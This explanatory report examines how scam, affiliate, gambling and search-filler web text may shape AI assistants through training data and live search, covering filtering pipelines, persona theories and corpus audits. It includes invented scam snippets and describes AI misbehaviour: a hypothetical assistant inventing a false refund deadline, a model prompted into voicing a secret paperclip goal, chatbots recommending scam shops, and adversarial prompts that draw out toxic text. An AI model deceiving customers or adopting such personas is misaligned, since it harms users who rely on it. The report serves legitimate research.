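# How spam, scam and search-engine text in training data affects the behaviour of AI assistants

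## Low-quality commercial text and its path into an assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to write by predicting how existing text continues. Developers train these models on trillions of words, most of them from the public web. The web contains a great deal of text published only to get clicks, sales, deposits or payments, some of it fraudulent. Developers try to filter this text out, but they don't catch all of it.

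A model trained on many fake shop and casino pages might retain only a few phone numbers from them. Or it might acquire a pushy tone, a sound understanding of how fraud works, or a readiness to mislead people. A scam link in an assistant's answer does not necessarily come from training, because the assistant's search tool may have just fetched it.

### The genres

Low-quality commercial text is web text of little use to readers that publishers make mainly to draw clicks, sales, deposits or payments. Most of it falls into four genres, which often overlap on one page. The samples below are invented.

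A scam page obtains money or personal data under a false pretence:

> Halden Air Refund Desk. Flight cancelled? Our official agents recover your full fare today. Call 555-0142 and have your card ready.

Google's spam policies for search classify imitating a well-known business and running a fake customer-support site as fraud. Real scam pages are often more elaborate. *ScamWorld* (2026), a set of recreated scam sites for testing AI systems that browse the web, documents a fake shop that used the name of the grocer ALDI. A sponsored Google listing led to the shop, and its product page showed counters that faked scarcity.

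An affiliate review earns its publisher a commission when a reader follows a link and buys:

> The AeroBlend 500 is the best blender of 2026! Powerful motor, sleek design, easy to clean. Tap here for today's lowest price.

Some affiliate sites publish reviews of products, such as blenders, that nobody there has tested. Google calls the worst of these pages "thin affiliation", meaning the publisher copies descriptions and reviews from the merchant and adds nothing.

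Gambling promotion urges the reader to open an account and pay money in:

> Top no-ID casinos! Join in 30 seconds, claim 200 free spins on your first deposit, cash out tonight.

Much gambling is legal, so a page like this is not necessarily fraudulent, but it may be placed deceptively. Google's examples of abuse include casino content on the site of a former elementary school and a "best casinos" page on a medical site, where the publisher exploits the reputation of a trusted site. A developer who blocks known casino addresses will therefore miss some of these pages.

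The last genre is filler for search engines. Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the craft of getting a page to appear high in search results, and SEO text is text written chiefly for that purpose:

> Need a plumber in Leeds? Finding a plumber in Leeds can be hard. Our guide to plumbers in Leeds will help you find the best Leeds plumber.

A mass-produced filler page can contain nothing false and still be of no help to the reader. Google's policy against such pages applies whether a person or an AI tool wrote them. The practice is old, and *GEOHunter* (2026), a study of a network that promotes content to AI search engines, cites earlier research on link-spam networks, botnets and campaigns for counterfeit goods. Google's definition of spam now also includes attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in its search results, which means that some people already write filler for language models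 to read.

The definition excludes honest advertising. An advertisement that gives the seller's name and a true price, and is labelled as advertising, is of some use to a buyer. Google accepts paid links if the site marks them as paid, and says good affiliate pages offer original reviews, rigorous testing or product comparisons.

Text that warns about scams is harder to separate from scam text because the two share so much vocabulary. "Fraudsters posing as Halden Air tell callers to have their card ready" contains most of the words used by the fake refund desk. A keyword count would group the two together, and a filter that removed every page about refund fraud would also remove the warnings.

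### From a web page to an assistant

If the fake refund desk goes online, the first step towards a model is a crawl, in which a program visits web pages and stores copies. Some developers run their own crawlers, and many use the public archive of the Common Crawl Foundation. Developers disclose little about what they do with the copies, but researchers at the Allen Institute for AI published the data and code for every stage of a model family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a starting collection of 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, with a cutoff at the end of 2024.

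Next, text extraction software strips away the page's code and layout and keeps the words. This removes the stolen airline logo and any countdown clock but leaves the sentences and the phone number.

The Olmo team then filtered the documents using a blocklist of spam and adult web addresses, along with rules on length, repetition, spam phrases and language, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates, including near-copies that differ only in a header or footer, reduced the count to 9.7 billion. If the fraudsters had put the refund desk page at a hundred addresses with small changes, this step might well have reduced the hundred copies to one. A classifier then scored each remaining document for quality, and the scores helped the team decide which to drop, keep or repeat, with the best repeated up to seven times.

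If the page gets through these steps, it enters pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Software first cuts the text into tokens, the units a model processes. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average for English at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The Olmo 3 pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens.

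For each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training lowers the sum of −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. On the refund page, for example, training raises the probability of "0142" after "Call 555-". The formula is the same for a fraudulent page as for an encyclopedia article, and it includes no penalty for correctly predicting a lie.

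This stage produces a base model, which continues documents. Given the heading "Halden Air Refund Desk", it would probably write the rest of a refund page, whether honest or fraudulent. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting a forum thread well requires modelling its participants' goals, writing styles and dispositions. They also note that a base model can already serve as a crude assistant if the developer formats the input as a dialogue. One early method put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question.

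Modern developers turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which uses example dialogues, then preference data (pairs of better and worse answers), then reinforcement learning, which makes answers that score well more likely. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine. Ettinger and colleagues also added a stage between the two, with 100 billion tokens of selected material. More than a fifth of it came from the higher-quality part of Common Crawl, so web text continues to shape a model until shortly before post-training.

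Developers use post-training to reward accurate, helpful answers and discourage harmful ones. This may remove behaviour that the base model learned from scam pages, or only make it rarer in the situations the developers thought to cover. A finding about a base model therefore has to be tested on the assistant before it can be assumed to apply there.

### Four kinds of trace

A trace is any measurable effect of a kind of training text on a model. The refund page could leave four kinds.

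Scam text in training data could leave a memorised string in the model. For example, a user asks for Halden Air's customer service number, and the assistant, with no access to search, answers with a scammer's number, 555-0142. Models do store such strings. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a case in which ChatGPT, told to repeat the word "poem" forever, eventually printed somebody's contact details, including phone numbers. Repeating a scam number can cost a user money, but the assistant may do so because it has a wrong fact, without any inclination to cheat.

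Low-quality commercial text in training data could affect an assistant's style. For example, a dentist might ask for a short notice about new opening hours and get "Don't wait! Book your spot today!" The notice is true, but its advertising language is wrong for the purpose. Scam pages use this kind of language, and so do many honest advertisements.

Training on scam text could instead teach the model how scams work. If a user asks about refund scams, the assistant explains that a fake agent offers to return the fare and asks for card details, supposedly to process the refund. Consumer-protection pages contain the same information. It is useful to a fraudster, and equally to an assistant whose user has pasted in a suspicious message and wants to know whether to call.

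The most worrying possibility is a disposition, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, even when nobody asked for it. Suppose a guest asks a small hotel's assistant about cancelling, and it replies that the refund offer expires in ten minutes, although no such deadline exists and the hotel never told it to say so. If the assistant similarly misleads people when it sells insurance or negotiates a delivery date, it has a disposition to deceive customers. One false deadline would be weak evidence of this, since models also make mistakes.

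Tests can confuse an assistant's knowledge and skill with its compliance or its unprompted behaviour. When a user asks for a fraudulent refund email and the assistant writes a good one, the email shows that the assistant has the knowledge, can write in the style, and complies with a harmful request. It doesn't show how the assistant would treat a customer when nobody had asked for fraud.

AI systems can fall for scams that they are able to recognise. *ScamWorld* tested web agents, assistants that click and type by themselves, on rebuilt copies of 363 scam sites and 53 legitimate ones. Many of the sites that deceived an agent during a task were ones the same agent could identify as scams when asked to assess them. A one-sentence warning made the agents harder to deceive but also made them fail more often on legitimate sites. If knowing about scams does not reliably keep an agent from falling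 for them, there is little reason to judge from that knowledge how the agent would treat other people.

### Text the assistant reads while answering

A model's training data stops at some date, so an assistant has to search for anything later. Sadeddine and colleagues describe the usual mechanism, retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds web documents that match the user's question, adds them to the prompt and has the model answer using them, without changing the model's parameters.

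Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, put this in a compact form:

M(Q || S(Q)) = R

When an assistant uses web search, the model receives the user's query together with the text the search returns, and generates its response from both. A fraudster who gets a page into the results changes that text, and therefore the response, without changing the model. Training on scam text would change the model itself, and could alter the response even when the search results contain no scams or when there is no search.

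OpenAI runs separate crawlers for training and search. GPTBot collects pages that may go into training, OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search results, and a third program, ChatGPT-User, can open a page during a conversation. A site owner can block one and allow another. But if the owner allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so the fake refund desk could reach ChatGPT through both its training data and its search results.

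Live retrieval alone can produce bad results. Luo and colleagues built queries from 100 sites they had verified as malicious and tested them on seven AI search products, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Copilot. Of the responses, 47% were risky, and 34% cited the harmful content directly. Training probably had little to do with this, because most of the phishing pages were likely too new for the models to have learned them. Phishing sites seldom last long, and the researchers gathered the addresses in late 2024, after the October 2023 cutoff they give for GPT-4's knowledge. The risk was higher when a query contained the malicious address than when it was in ordinary language.

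Reports from 2026 are harder to interpret. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, describes a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots about 151 brands. Risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a shop, 57% recommended it. Results were worse for smaller brands and for questions about a brand's regional websites. *GEOHunter* mentions one possible explanation from earlier work, which is that a search returns bad pages when few good ones exist. This fits live retrieval well, but a brand with few honest pages in the search results also has few in the training data, so the pattern could come from either route.

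The same difficulty affects other findings. Peigné and Portocarrero (2026), in *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites*, tested seven chatbots in ten European countries and found Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok promoting unlicensed casinos. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes a real case resembling the Halden Air page, in which chatbots and search engines directed customers to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks. The victim loses money whether the bad recommendation came from training data or live search, but a count of such recommendations is weak evidence about training until someone repeats the questions with search switched off.

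### What would show cause

To show that low-quality commercial text changes an assistant's dispositions, an experimenter needs two models whose training data differ only in this text. The experimenter gives both models the same post-training, then the same ordinary requests, without access to search, in situations where deception would be advantageous but nobody has suggested it. The effect is the share of responses in which the model trained with the text misleads the user, minus the same share for the model trained without it.

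Comparing two companies' assistants cannot replace a controlled experiment, because the assistants differ in nearly everything. Even a controlled experiment can mislead. When text is removed from the training data, whatever replaces it has effects of its own. Two training runs on identical data can also diverge by chance, so one pair of models may not be enough. Rare behaviour takes many trials to detect. An assistant that deceives one customer in ten thousand would almost certainly deceive no one in a test of five hundred conversations. It would also help to train a third model whose extra text consists of warnings about the same frauds. If it changed as much as M₊, the model given the fraudulent text, the cause would be the subject of fraud and not the fraudulent text itself.

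Developers already run very similar experiments for other purposes. To judge a candidate dataset, Ettinger and colleagues trained a model further on five billion tokens from it mixed with five billion tokens of web text, and compared it with a model given ten billion tokens of web text alone. They added promising sources to larger mixes, gave the resulting models instruction training and tested them again to see whether the gains lasted. The tests measured skills such as mathematics, coding and question answering. The same procedure would come close to the standard if it used scam pages as the dataset and measured unprompted deception. However, the baseline's ordinary web text would also contain some spam, so the experiment would compare more spam with less.

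## Theoretical reasons to expect an effect, and reasons to doubt it

A model that predicts scam pages well has learned how scammers write. There are two main accounts of how this affects the model once it is trained as an assistant. In the persona account, the scammer is one of many characters the model can play, and the assistant may take on some of that character's traits. In the source-aware account, the model has learned that such writing belongs on scam pages, and it writes that way only when a prompt resembles one. Each account has some experimental support, though the experiments used insecure code, insults, trivia and invented biographies instead of scam text.

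### The persona account

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, describe the account in four steps. First, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, the characters whose words it can write, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. This distribution includes competing guesses about the "Assistant" in a dialogue, such as whether it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Second, each post-training example pairs a user's message with a reply, which gives more weight to guesses under which the Assistant would give that reply and less to the others. Third, the result is still a distribution, so which Assistant a user meets depends partly on chance and the content of the conversation. Fourth, the traits of this character largely determine how the product behaves.

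The second step applies Bayes' rule. The weight of a persona h after the example is proportional to P(h) × P(y | x, h), its earlier weight times the probability that it would have given that reply. Suppose an honest agent is three times as likely as a swindler to give the reply in the example. Ten such independent examples would cut the swindler's odds by a factor of about 59,000. But if both would give the same reply, the example doesn't change the odds. The fake agent at the Halden Air refund desk could answer questions about baggage and opening hours correctly, and lie only when someone has a card ready. Thousands of polite answers about baggage would not lower that character's odds. Developers need examples where the honest and the dishonest agent would reply differently, and they can't write one for every situation.

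Scam pages like this one also imitate customer service, which is close to an assistant's job. On the persona account, this is a more specific reason for concern than the presence of bad people on the web.

The evidence for the account comes mostly from training on narrow sets of examples. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. They explain emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a few bad examples, in the same way. They also began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock goal in stories about dangerous AI. They find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal, so the character probably came from pretraining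 text. The case shows that the character was still available after post-training, but because the opening words already implied a secret, it is weak evidence of how often the character would appear without such a prompt.

Research on the internals of models also gives reason to expect an effect. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona directions formed early in pretraining still steer the finished assistant. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which is closer to a direct test, researchers trained a persona with chosen values into a model from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a gap that could easily be chance. Most of the difference appeared only after post-training. If scam text worked the same way, an assistant could be affected even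 if its base model looked unaffected. However, the post-training in this experiment was designed to tie the assistant to the chosen persona, which no developer deliberately does with a scammer's persona.

Post-training may also weaken some traits more than others. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) found that training can make a model more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to a particular attribute. The effects generally keep their direction.

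Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant's character explains everything an assistant does. In one alternative they describe, a model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to switch to whichever persona holds a user's attention, even though no single persona has that goal. The reward could make an assistant pushy in this way, and the sales pages in its pretraining data would have contributed little beyond the phrasing.

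### The source-aware account

Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) introduced *The Pile*, an open training collection of 825 gibibytes, and argued that cleaning the training set is an unproductive way to deal with undesirable output. They reasoned that a person who reads a racist text does not immediately adopt its views and can decide to ignore them. They called giving models the same ability an essential direction for research, but said that the technology was not there yet, and they left some datasets out of the collection in the meantime. They offered no evidence that existing models could do this, so their argument was a hope about future ones.

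A weaker version of the idea is that the ordinary training objective already pushes a model to limit each style of writing to the contexts where it occurs, without the model having to judge anything. Training raises the probability of "claim your free spins" where those words follow, which is mostly on gambling pages. A model that also gave the phrase a high probability in a guide to tax forms would predict the guide badly, and training would correct it.

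How well this protects a user depends on the prompt. Divide the training text into low-quality commercial text, J, and everything else, O. For a prompt c, an ideal predictor mixes the two:

P(next | c) = s × P(next | c, J) + (1 − s) × P(next | c, O)

The weight s is the junk share of the prediction, and Bayes' rule gives it:

s = πr / (πr + 1 − π)

Here π is the proportion of J in the training text, and r is how many times more common the prompt is in J than in O. Suppose J makes up 5% of the text. If a plain help question is 20 times more common in O than in J, r is 1/20 and the junk share is about 0.3%. If a query about casino bonuses is 30 times more common in J than in O, r is 30 and the junk share is about 61%. These inputs are invented, but they show how much the junk share can vary between prompts with the same training data.

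| J as a proportion of training text | Junk share, help question | Junk share, casino-bonus query |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 77% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 61% |
| 2.5% | 0.1% | 43% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 23% |

Filtering is proportionally less effective where the risk is greatest. If a developer removes half of the low-quality commercial text, cutting it from 5% of the training data to about 2.5%, the junk share of the prediction halves for the help question but falls only from 61% to 43% for the casino query. At 1%, this text would still supply nearly a quarter of the prediction for the casino query.

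Not everything on a casino page is misleading, so the probability of a misleading answer differs from the junk share. Suppose that 40% of continuations in junk text contain a false deadline, against 1% in other text. The ideal predictor would then include a false deadline in about 25% of its continuations of the casino query and 1.1% of its continuations of the help question. Without junk text in the training data, both figures would be 1%. An experimenter would need roughly 150,000 conversations with each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1.1% and 1.0% with a standard statistical test.

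### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats the prompt as fixed, but a model's own words become part of the context for its next ones, so a reply that starts to sound like a scam page is likely to continue like one. If the model writes a false deadline in reply to the help question, the junk share rises from 0.3% to about 9.5%, because that sentence is 40 times more common in J. A second such sentence would raise the share to about 81% if it counted as independent evidence.

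The calculation also assumes that all text falls into one of two kinds, and that the model has learned their proportions exactly. In practice the two kinds are mixed, since a useful blender review may carry affiliate links and the casino page on a medical site sits among honest ones. More seriously, the formula gives each kind of text a separate set of predictions, while a real model uses the same parameters for all text. Training on scam pages could shift those parameters and so affect answers about baggage too. The persona account predicts this effect, but the calculation rules it out by assumption, so the 0.3% is not evidence against that account.

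Post-training changes these numbers in ways that are hard to estimate. An assistant's prompts come in a dialogue format that is presumably rare on spam pages, which lowers r for every question. Training on examples of honest answers lowers it further, at least for similar questions. If those examples cut the odds of J by a factor of 100 for the casino query, its junk share would fall from 61% to about 1.6%. The reduction might be much smaller if the developer included no examples about gambling. A change in odds also may not be the right way to describe what post-training does. Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong for the evidence to say that fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) simply reweights the probabilities a model already assigns to different kinds of writer.

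### Evidence that models use source cues

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether models can separate useful text from junk. They trained small models on invented biographies and measured how many facts each model stored. In one experiment, an eighth of the tokens described people who each appeared 100 times in training. The rest, which they called junk, described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared. The junk cut the models' capacity for the useful facts by a factor of 20. When each useful fact appeared 1,000 times instead, capacity was only 1.3 times lower than with 100 exposures and no junk.

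Allen-Zhu and Li then put a special token at the start of every useful biography. The loss at 100 exposures fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, although the models were given no explanation of the token. They compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, and conclude that a model can learn by itself which sources are rich in knowledge.

When the junk instead repeated facts about the same thousand people, it did no harm. Mass-produced search-engine filler may resemble this harmless junk, while scam pages with constantly changing shop names and phone numbers are closer to the harmful kind. The comparison is loose because the useful and useless biographies had the same form and differed only in the token that marked them. Real spam usually also differs from useful text in style, which should make it easier for a model to separate. The experiment also measured how well a model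 stores facts, and a model that does this efficiently can still mislead people.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried the same idea on real web text. They put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the average test score of a standard model trained on 50% more text.

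Domain names in the prompt could also steer the model. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting with Wikipedia's address made the generated text less toxic. The standard model, which had never received addresses as labels, showed a weaker version of this last effect. It had therefore learned some connection between source and tone from ordinary pretraining, which the source-aware account depends on. However, adding addresses invented to suit each of the ten main tests changed the standard model's average score by only 0.1 points.

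When Gao, Wettig and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, the gain in average score was the same, so it did not depend on the meaning of the domain names. They offer two possible explanations: the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or it may organise the text better without any knowledge of quality. The second would be enough to confine casino language to casino pages, but would not by itself mean that the model recognises a casino page as deceptive. Domain labels, like blocklists, would also miss pages planted on trusted sites. The researchers ran each experiment once and did not study post-training.

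Source labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that training with labels made models worse at inferring what kind of text a short prompt came from. The gap closed with longer prompts. Many questions to assistants are short, so they may give a model little information about this.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the question of conduct. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. They used an automatic classifier to score each sentence for toxicity, then put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it according to its score. The resulting model was still trained on all the offensive text. When prompted with the "good" marker, it had an average toxicity score of 0.0011,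 against 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining, and it kept roughly the same abilities. Filtering out the bad text also worked well, but on two of the three tasks studied it reduced general ability more than any other method.

Korbak and colleagues also tried introducing the markers partway through ordinary pretraining. The resulting models always scored worse than models trained with markers throughout, even when the late stage covered half of the training data. Habits that a model had already learned from unmarked text were harder to remove than habits learned with markers, and ordinary assistants are trained on scam pages without markers.

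Labelling the unwanted text did not stop models from producing it, either. Korbak and colleagues used another model to search for prompts that would draw it out, and the prompts kept getting more effective over ten rounds, with no sign of levelling off. The models trained with markers resisted much better than the ordinary ones. Still, the result is what one would expect if a model has learned both how to write offensive text and when not to, and a clever prompt can undo the learned restraint. A model that learned scam writing from clearly labelled examples might be open to the same kind of attack.

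### Sorting sources and trusting them

Some evidence suggests that models learn more from sources that were reliable earlier in training. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) fine-tuned a model on statements each marked with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag agreed with the question-and-answer pairs in the data, while those with the second contradicted them. In a second round of training on new statements, the model learned more from those with the first tag. The effect was small, first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters, and grew with model size.

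The separation was far from complete, because the model also absorbed some of the unreliable statements. On one test it learned more from a tag it had never seen than from the reliable one, which the researchers could not explain. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that the more reliable an annotation was during training, the more readily a fine-tuned model followed it later, even when the annotation marked the wrong answer. Such learned trust could help a fraudster who imitates a reliable source.

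Assistants seem to give little weight to a source's reliability when they read a claim in a prompt. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a named news site gave a certain figure, and asked again. Across nearly 670,000 trials, the models were barely more likely than chance to change their answers more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. A site's popularity mattered about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had a large effect. Newer and larger models did no better. Simple instructions, such as asking the model to rate the source first, helped. This resembles the *ScamWorld* result, where agents were deceived by sites that they could identify as scams when asked.

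Two related studies show that models differ in how much they take a source's stated reliability into account. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models shifted substantially towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt gave its accuracy as 0%. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) found that Claude and Gemma responded more to a source with a stated reliability of 90%, while Qwen followed misleading sources at similar rates whether the stated figure was 20%, 50% or 90%.

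These experiments tested only how models handle claims in a prompt, so a model might still have sorted its training text well. But they do count against the stronger idea in *The Pile*, that a model will recognise bad text and disregard it. The weaker idea, that a model associates a style of writing with the contexts where it occurs, has better support.

### Where the predictions differ

Both accounts predict that more gambling text in pretraining will produce more casino-like answers to casino-like prompts, so a test made only of such prompts cannot distinguish them. An ordinary request with no trace of spam, such as the hotel guest's question about cancelling, would be more informative. If models trained on more scam text misled that guest more often, the result would support the persona account, because the source-aware account predicts almost no change. But Marks and colleagues give no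 size for the effect, so a null result would be hard to count against their account.

Under the persona account, pages written by fraudsters should change an assistant's behaviour more than warnings about the same frauds, because only the fraudsters' pages teach the model to write as a fraudster. Under the source-aware account, neither should affect ordinary conversations, though both could improve the assistant's knowledge of fraud. If the source-aware account is right, labelling scam pages as scams during pretraining, without removing them, should reduce any effect they have on ordinary answers. Under the persona account, the model could still adopt a fraudster's persona despite the labels.

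A small amount of further training on bad examples could then expose the difference. If the persona account is right, a model trained on more scam text should become dishonest more quickly, and on subjects unrelated to the examples. If the source-aware account is right, the change should stay close to the subject and format of the examples. A researcher who traces a deceptive answer back to the training data should find texts by or about manipulative people on any subject under the persona account, and pages that resemble the prompt under the source-aware account.

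## Audits of how much commercial text the training data contains

The amount of casino-like text in the training data partly determines how strongly a casino query draws such text from a model. The 5% in the worked example was invented, but researchers can estimate the real proportion in a publicly downloadable corpus by sorting its pages into kinds and counting them. Companies such as OpenAI don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer its contents. One clue is the list of tokens a model uses.

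None of the audits has a category that matches low-quality commercial text. Some count all text that sells something, including pages from honest shops, and others count all low-quality text, including bad machine translation. Their results therefore give only a rough range for how much low-quality commercial text the training data contains.

### Sorting pages by address, topic, format and register

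The simplest way to sort a crawl is by web address, for example by counting the pages from known casino sites. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) rejects addresses as too fine-grained. Its 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl contained 18,500 sites with more than a thousand pages each and 14.7 million smaller ones, which is too many to check by hand.

Wettig and colleagues gave each page one of 24 topic labels and one of 24 format labels. The topic is the page's subject, and the format covers its style, purpose and origin. Topic labels are of little help in finding scams, because a page used for refund fraud has the same subject as a page that warns about it. Topic labels also group gambling with chess and video games under Games. The format labels are more useful because they include Product Page and Spam / Ads.

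Linguists use a similar idea called register, a kind of text defined by its situation and purpose, such as news, instructions or advertising. The register classifier in the audits below can give a page several labels or none, whereas the format classifier gives exactly one. A register audit could therefore count a travel blog that sells tours as both narrative and advertising.

All these audits work in roughly the same way. People write definitions, label a sample of pages by hand or with a large language model, then train a smaller model on those labels and use it to label the whole corpus. Wettig and colleagues used 80,000 pages labelled by Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, for the final round of training. Their classifier has only 140 million parameters. It receives a page's address and text but not its layout, so it can't detect a stolen logo or a countdown clock.

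### Commercial text in English corpora

Wettig and colleagues cleaned their sample with simple rules and removed duplicates before counting the formats in it. Several of those formats could contain low-quality commercial text.

| Format | Share of the sample | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Product Page | 11.5% | Descriptions and promotions of products or services, including university courses |
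| Content Listing | 7.9% | Site maps, search results, product catalogues |
| Listicle | 3.1% | "Top 10" articles and similar lists |
| Spam / Ads | 2.2% | Spam, keyword stuffing for search engines, short advertisements, pages with no apparent purpose |
| User Review | 1.9% | Reviews posted by users |

Spam / Ads is the category closest to low-quality commercial text. Its 2.2% share would amount to about 130 billion tokens in a training set as large as Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Replacing the 5% in the earlier formula with 2.2%, while keeping a casino query 30 times more common in junk than elsewhere, lowers the junk share of the prediction from 61% to 40%.

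The true figure for low-quality commercial text is probably higher than 2.2%, because much of it would fall under other formats. The plumber page would probably count as Spam / Ads, but the AeroBlend blender review could count as a Product Page or, as part of a "best blenders" article, a Listicle. The fake refund desk might count as Customer Support. Adding all the product pages would make the estimate far too high, though, since many belong to ordinary shops with real goods and accurate prices.

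Classification errors also matter more for a small category. Wettig and colleagues checked their format classifier on the 79% of pages where the large model was at least 75% confident of its own label. The classifier gave the same label as the large model on 91.8% of these pages, and on 80.5% for the format with the lowest agreement. This check compares one model with another, so it would not reveal errors that both make. Suppose the classifier finds 80% of the real spam pages. If it also mislabels 1% of all other pages as spam, a measured spam share of 2.2% corresponds to a true share of about 1.5%. If it mislabels none of them, the true share is about 2.8%.

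The largest register counts come from HPLT, a European academic project that builds open text collections from the Internet Archive and Common Crawl. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, describe version 2, which covers 193 languages. They labelled its pages with a classifier trained on web pages sorted into registers by hand. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, then counted the English tokens available in each register so that they could train models on one register at a time. They counted 421 billion tokens labelled "informational persuasion", which they describe as advertisements and commercial sites.

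| Register | English tokens (billions), Myntti and colleagues | English pages with only this label, Burchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Informational description | 695 | 27.1% |
| Narrative, including news and blogs | 545 | 18.1% |
| Informational persuasion | 421 | 10.8% |
| Opinion | 416 | 5.4% |
| Interactive discussion | 314 | 6.5% |
| Machine translation | 306 | 3.3% |
| How-to and instructions | 100 | 1.8% |
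| Spoken | 32 | 0.2% |
| Lyrical | 20 | 0.5% |

The 421 billion tokens are about 15% of the sum of the nine counts, but that may not be their share of the dataset, because a page with several labels may be counted in more than one row and a page with no label is counted in none. Myntti and colleagues also list more tokens for "description of a thing or person" (781 billion) than for informational description, the register that contains it. They may have treated pages with several labels differently in the two rows, so the token counts are better for indicating scale than for calculating shares.

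Informational persuasion was the only label on 10.8% of English pages, and another 23.6% had more than one label. So between 10.8% and 34.4% of English pages had the informational persuasion label, depending on how many of the multi-label pages had it.

The classifier's labels are imperfect. Burchell and colleagues report an average F1 score of 77% for the languages used in its training. F1 combines the proportion of assigned labels that are correct with the proportion of correct labels that the classifier finds. The register is defined by a text's purpose, not its quality, so text from an honest shop counts, while an affiliate review may be classed as opinion instead. Myntti and colleagues used a version of the corpus without HPLT's final cleaning, in case cleaning had removed more of some registers than others. The cleaned version probably contains fewer than 421 billion tokens of this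 kind.

Product pages and spam together make up 13.7% of Wettig and colleagues' sample, which is within the HPLT limits. The two projects used different crawls, labels and cleaning, so the agreement may be partly coincidence. Still, both suggest that at least a tenth of English web text sells something. Spam in the narrow sense probably makes up a few per cent.

### Labels that describe a page in more detail

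Giving each page only one label works badly for commercial text, because a page can teach and sell at the same time. Two newer labelling schemes reduce this problem. For one of them, *Essential-Web v1.0*, Essential AI (2025) labelled 23.6 billion Common Crawl documents in twelve categories, including subject, page type, reasoning depth and technical correctness. One of the page-type categories reuses the formats from Wettig and colleagues. Each page has a main label in every category and can have a second, so a blender guide could be both a Tutorial and a Product Page. Anyone with the data can select or exclude advertisements with a short database query.

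In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) use small models to label each document with 18 properties. One property, "commercial bias", rates on five levels how far commercial interests affect a page's objectivity. Another rates how much of the text is information and how much is repetition. The researchers have released labels for more than three billion documents from widely used training corpora, in English and 14 other European languages.

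Searching for documents with strong commercial bias and little information would identify low-quality commercial text better than any format label. It would still miss a detailed, well-written investment scam, because none of the properties measures fraud specifically. The labels again come from models that imitate larger models. Idahl and colleagues tested their models on 3,000 documents against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the best had an overall agreement score of 0.779 out of 1.

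Idahl and colleagues justify the commercial-bias label by saying that text dominated by marketing "may degrade model objectivity". This claim bears on how assistants behave, but they offer it as a reason to filter such text and do not test it.

### Other languages

English may not be typical. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) applied an updated register classifier to a newer version of the collection and found much larger shares of informational persuasion in several European languages. This register made up 37% of documents in Czech, 36% in Polish and Slovak, 33% in Danish, 32% in French and Dutch, and 31% in German. In all seven languages, it was more common than narrative, the register that includes news. Much of it fell under the classifier's label "description with intent to sell".

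In some languages with less text online, most documents were narrative rather than advertising, including 84% in Nepali and 77% in Somali. In up to 25 languages, many of them African, more than half of the documents came from Bible websites. The classifier may also be less reliable in languages it was not trained on, where the earlier version's average F1 score fell from 77% to 66%.

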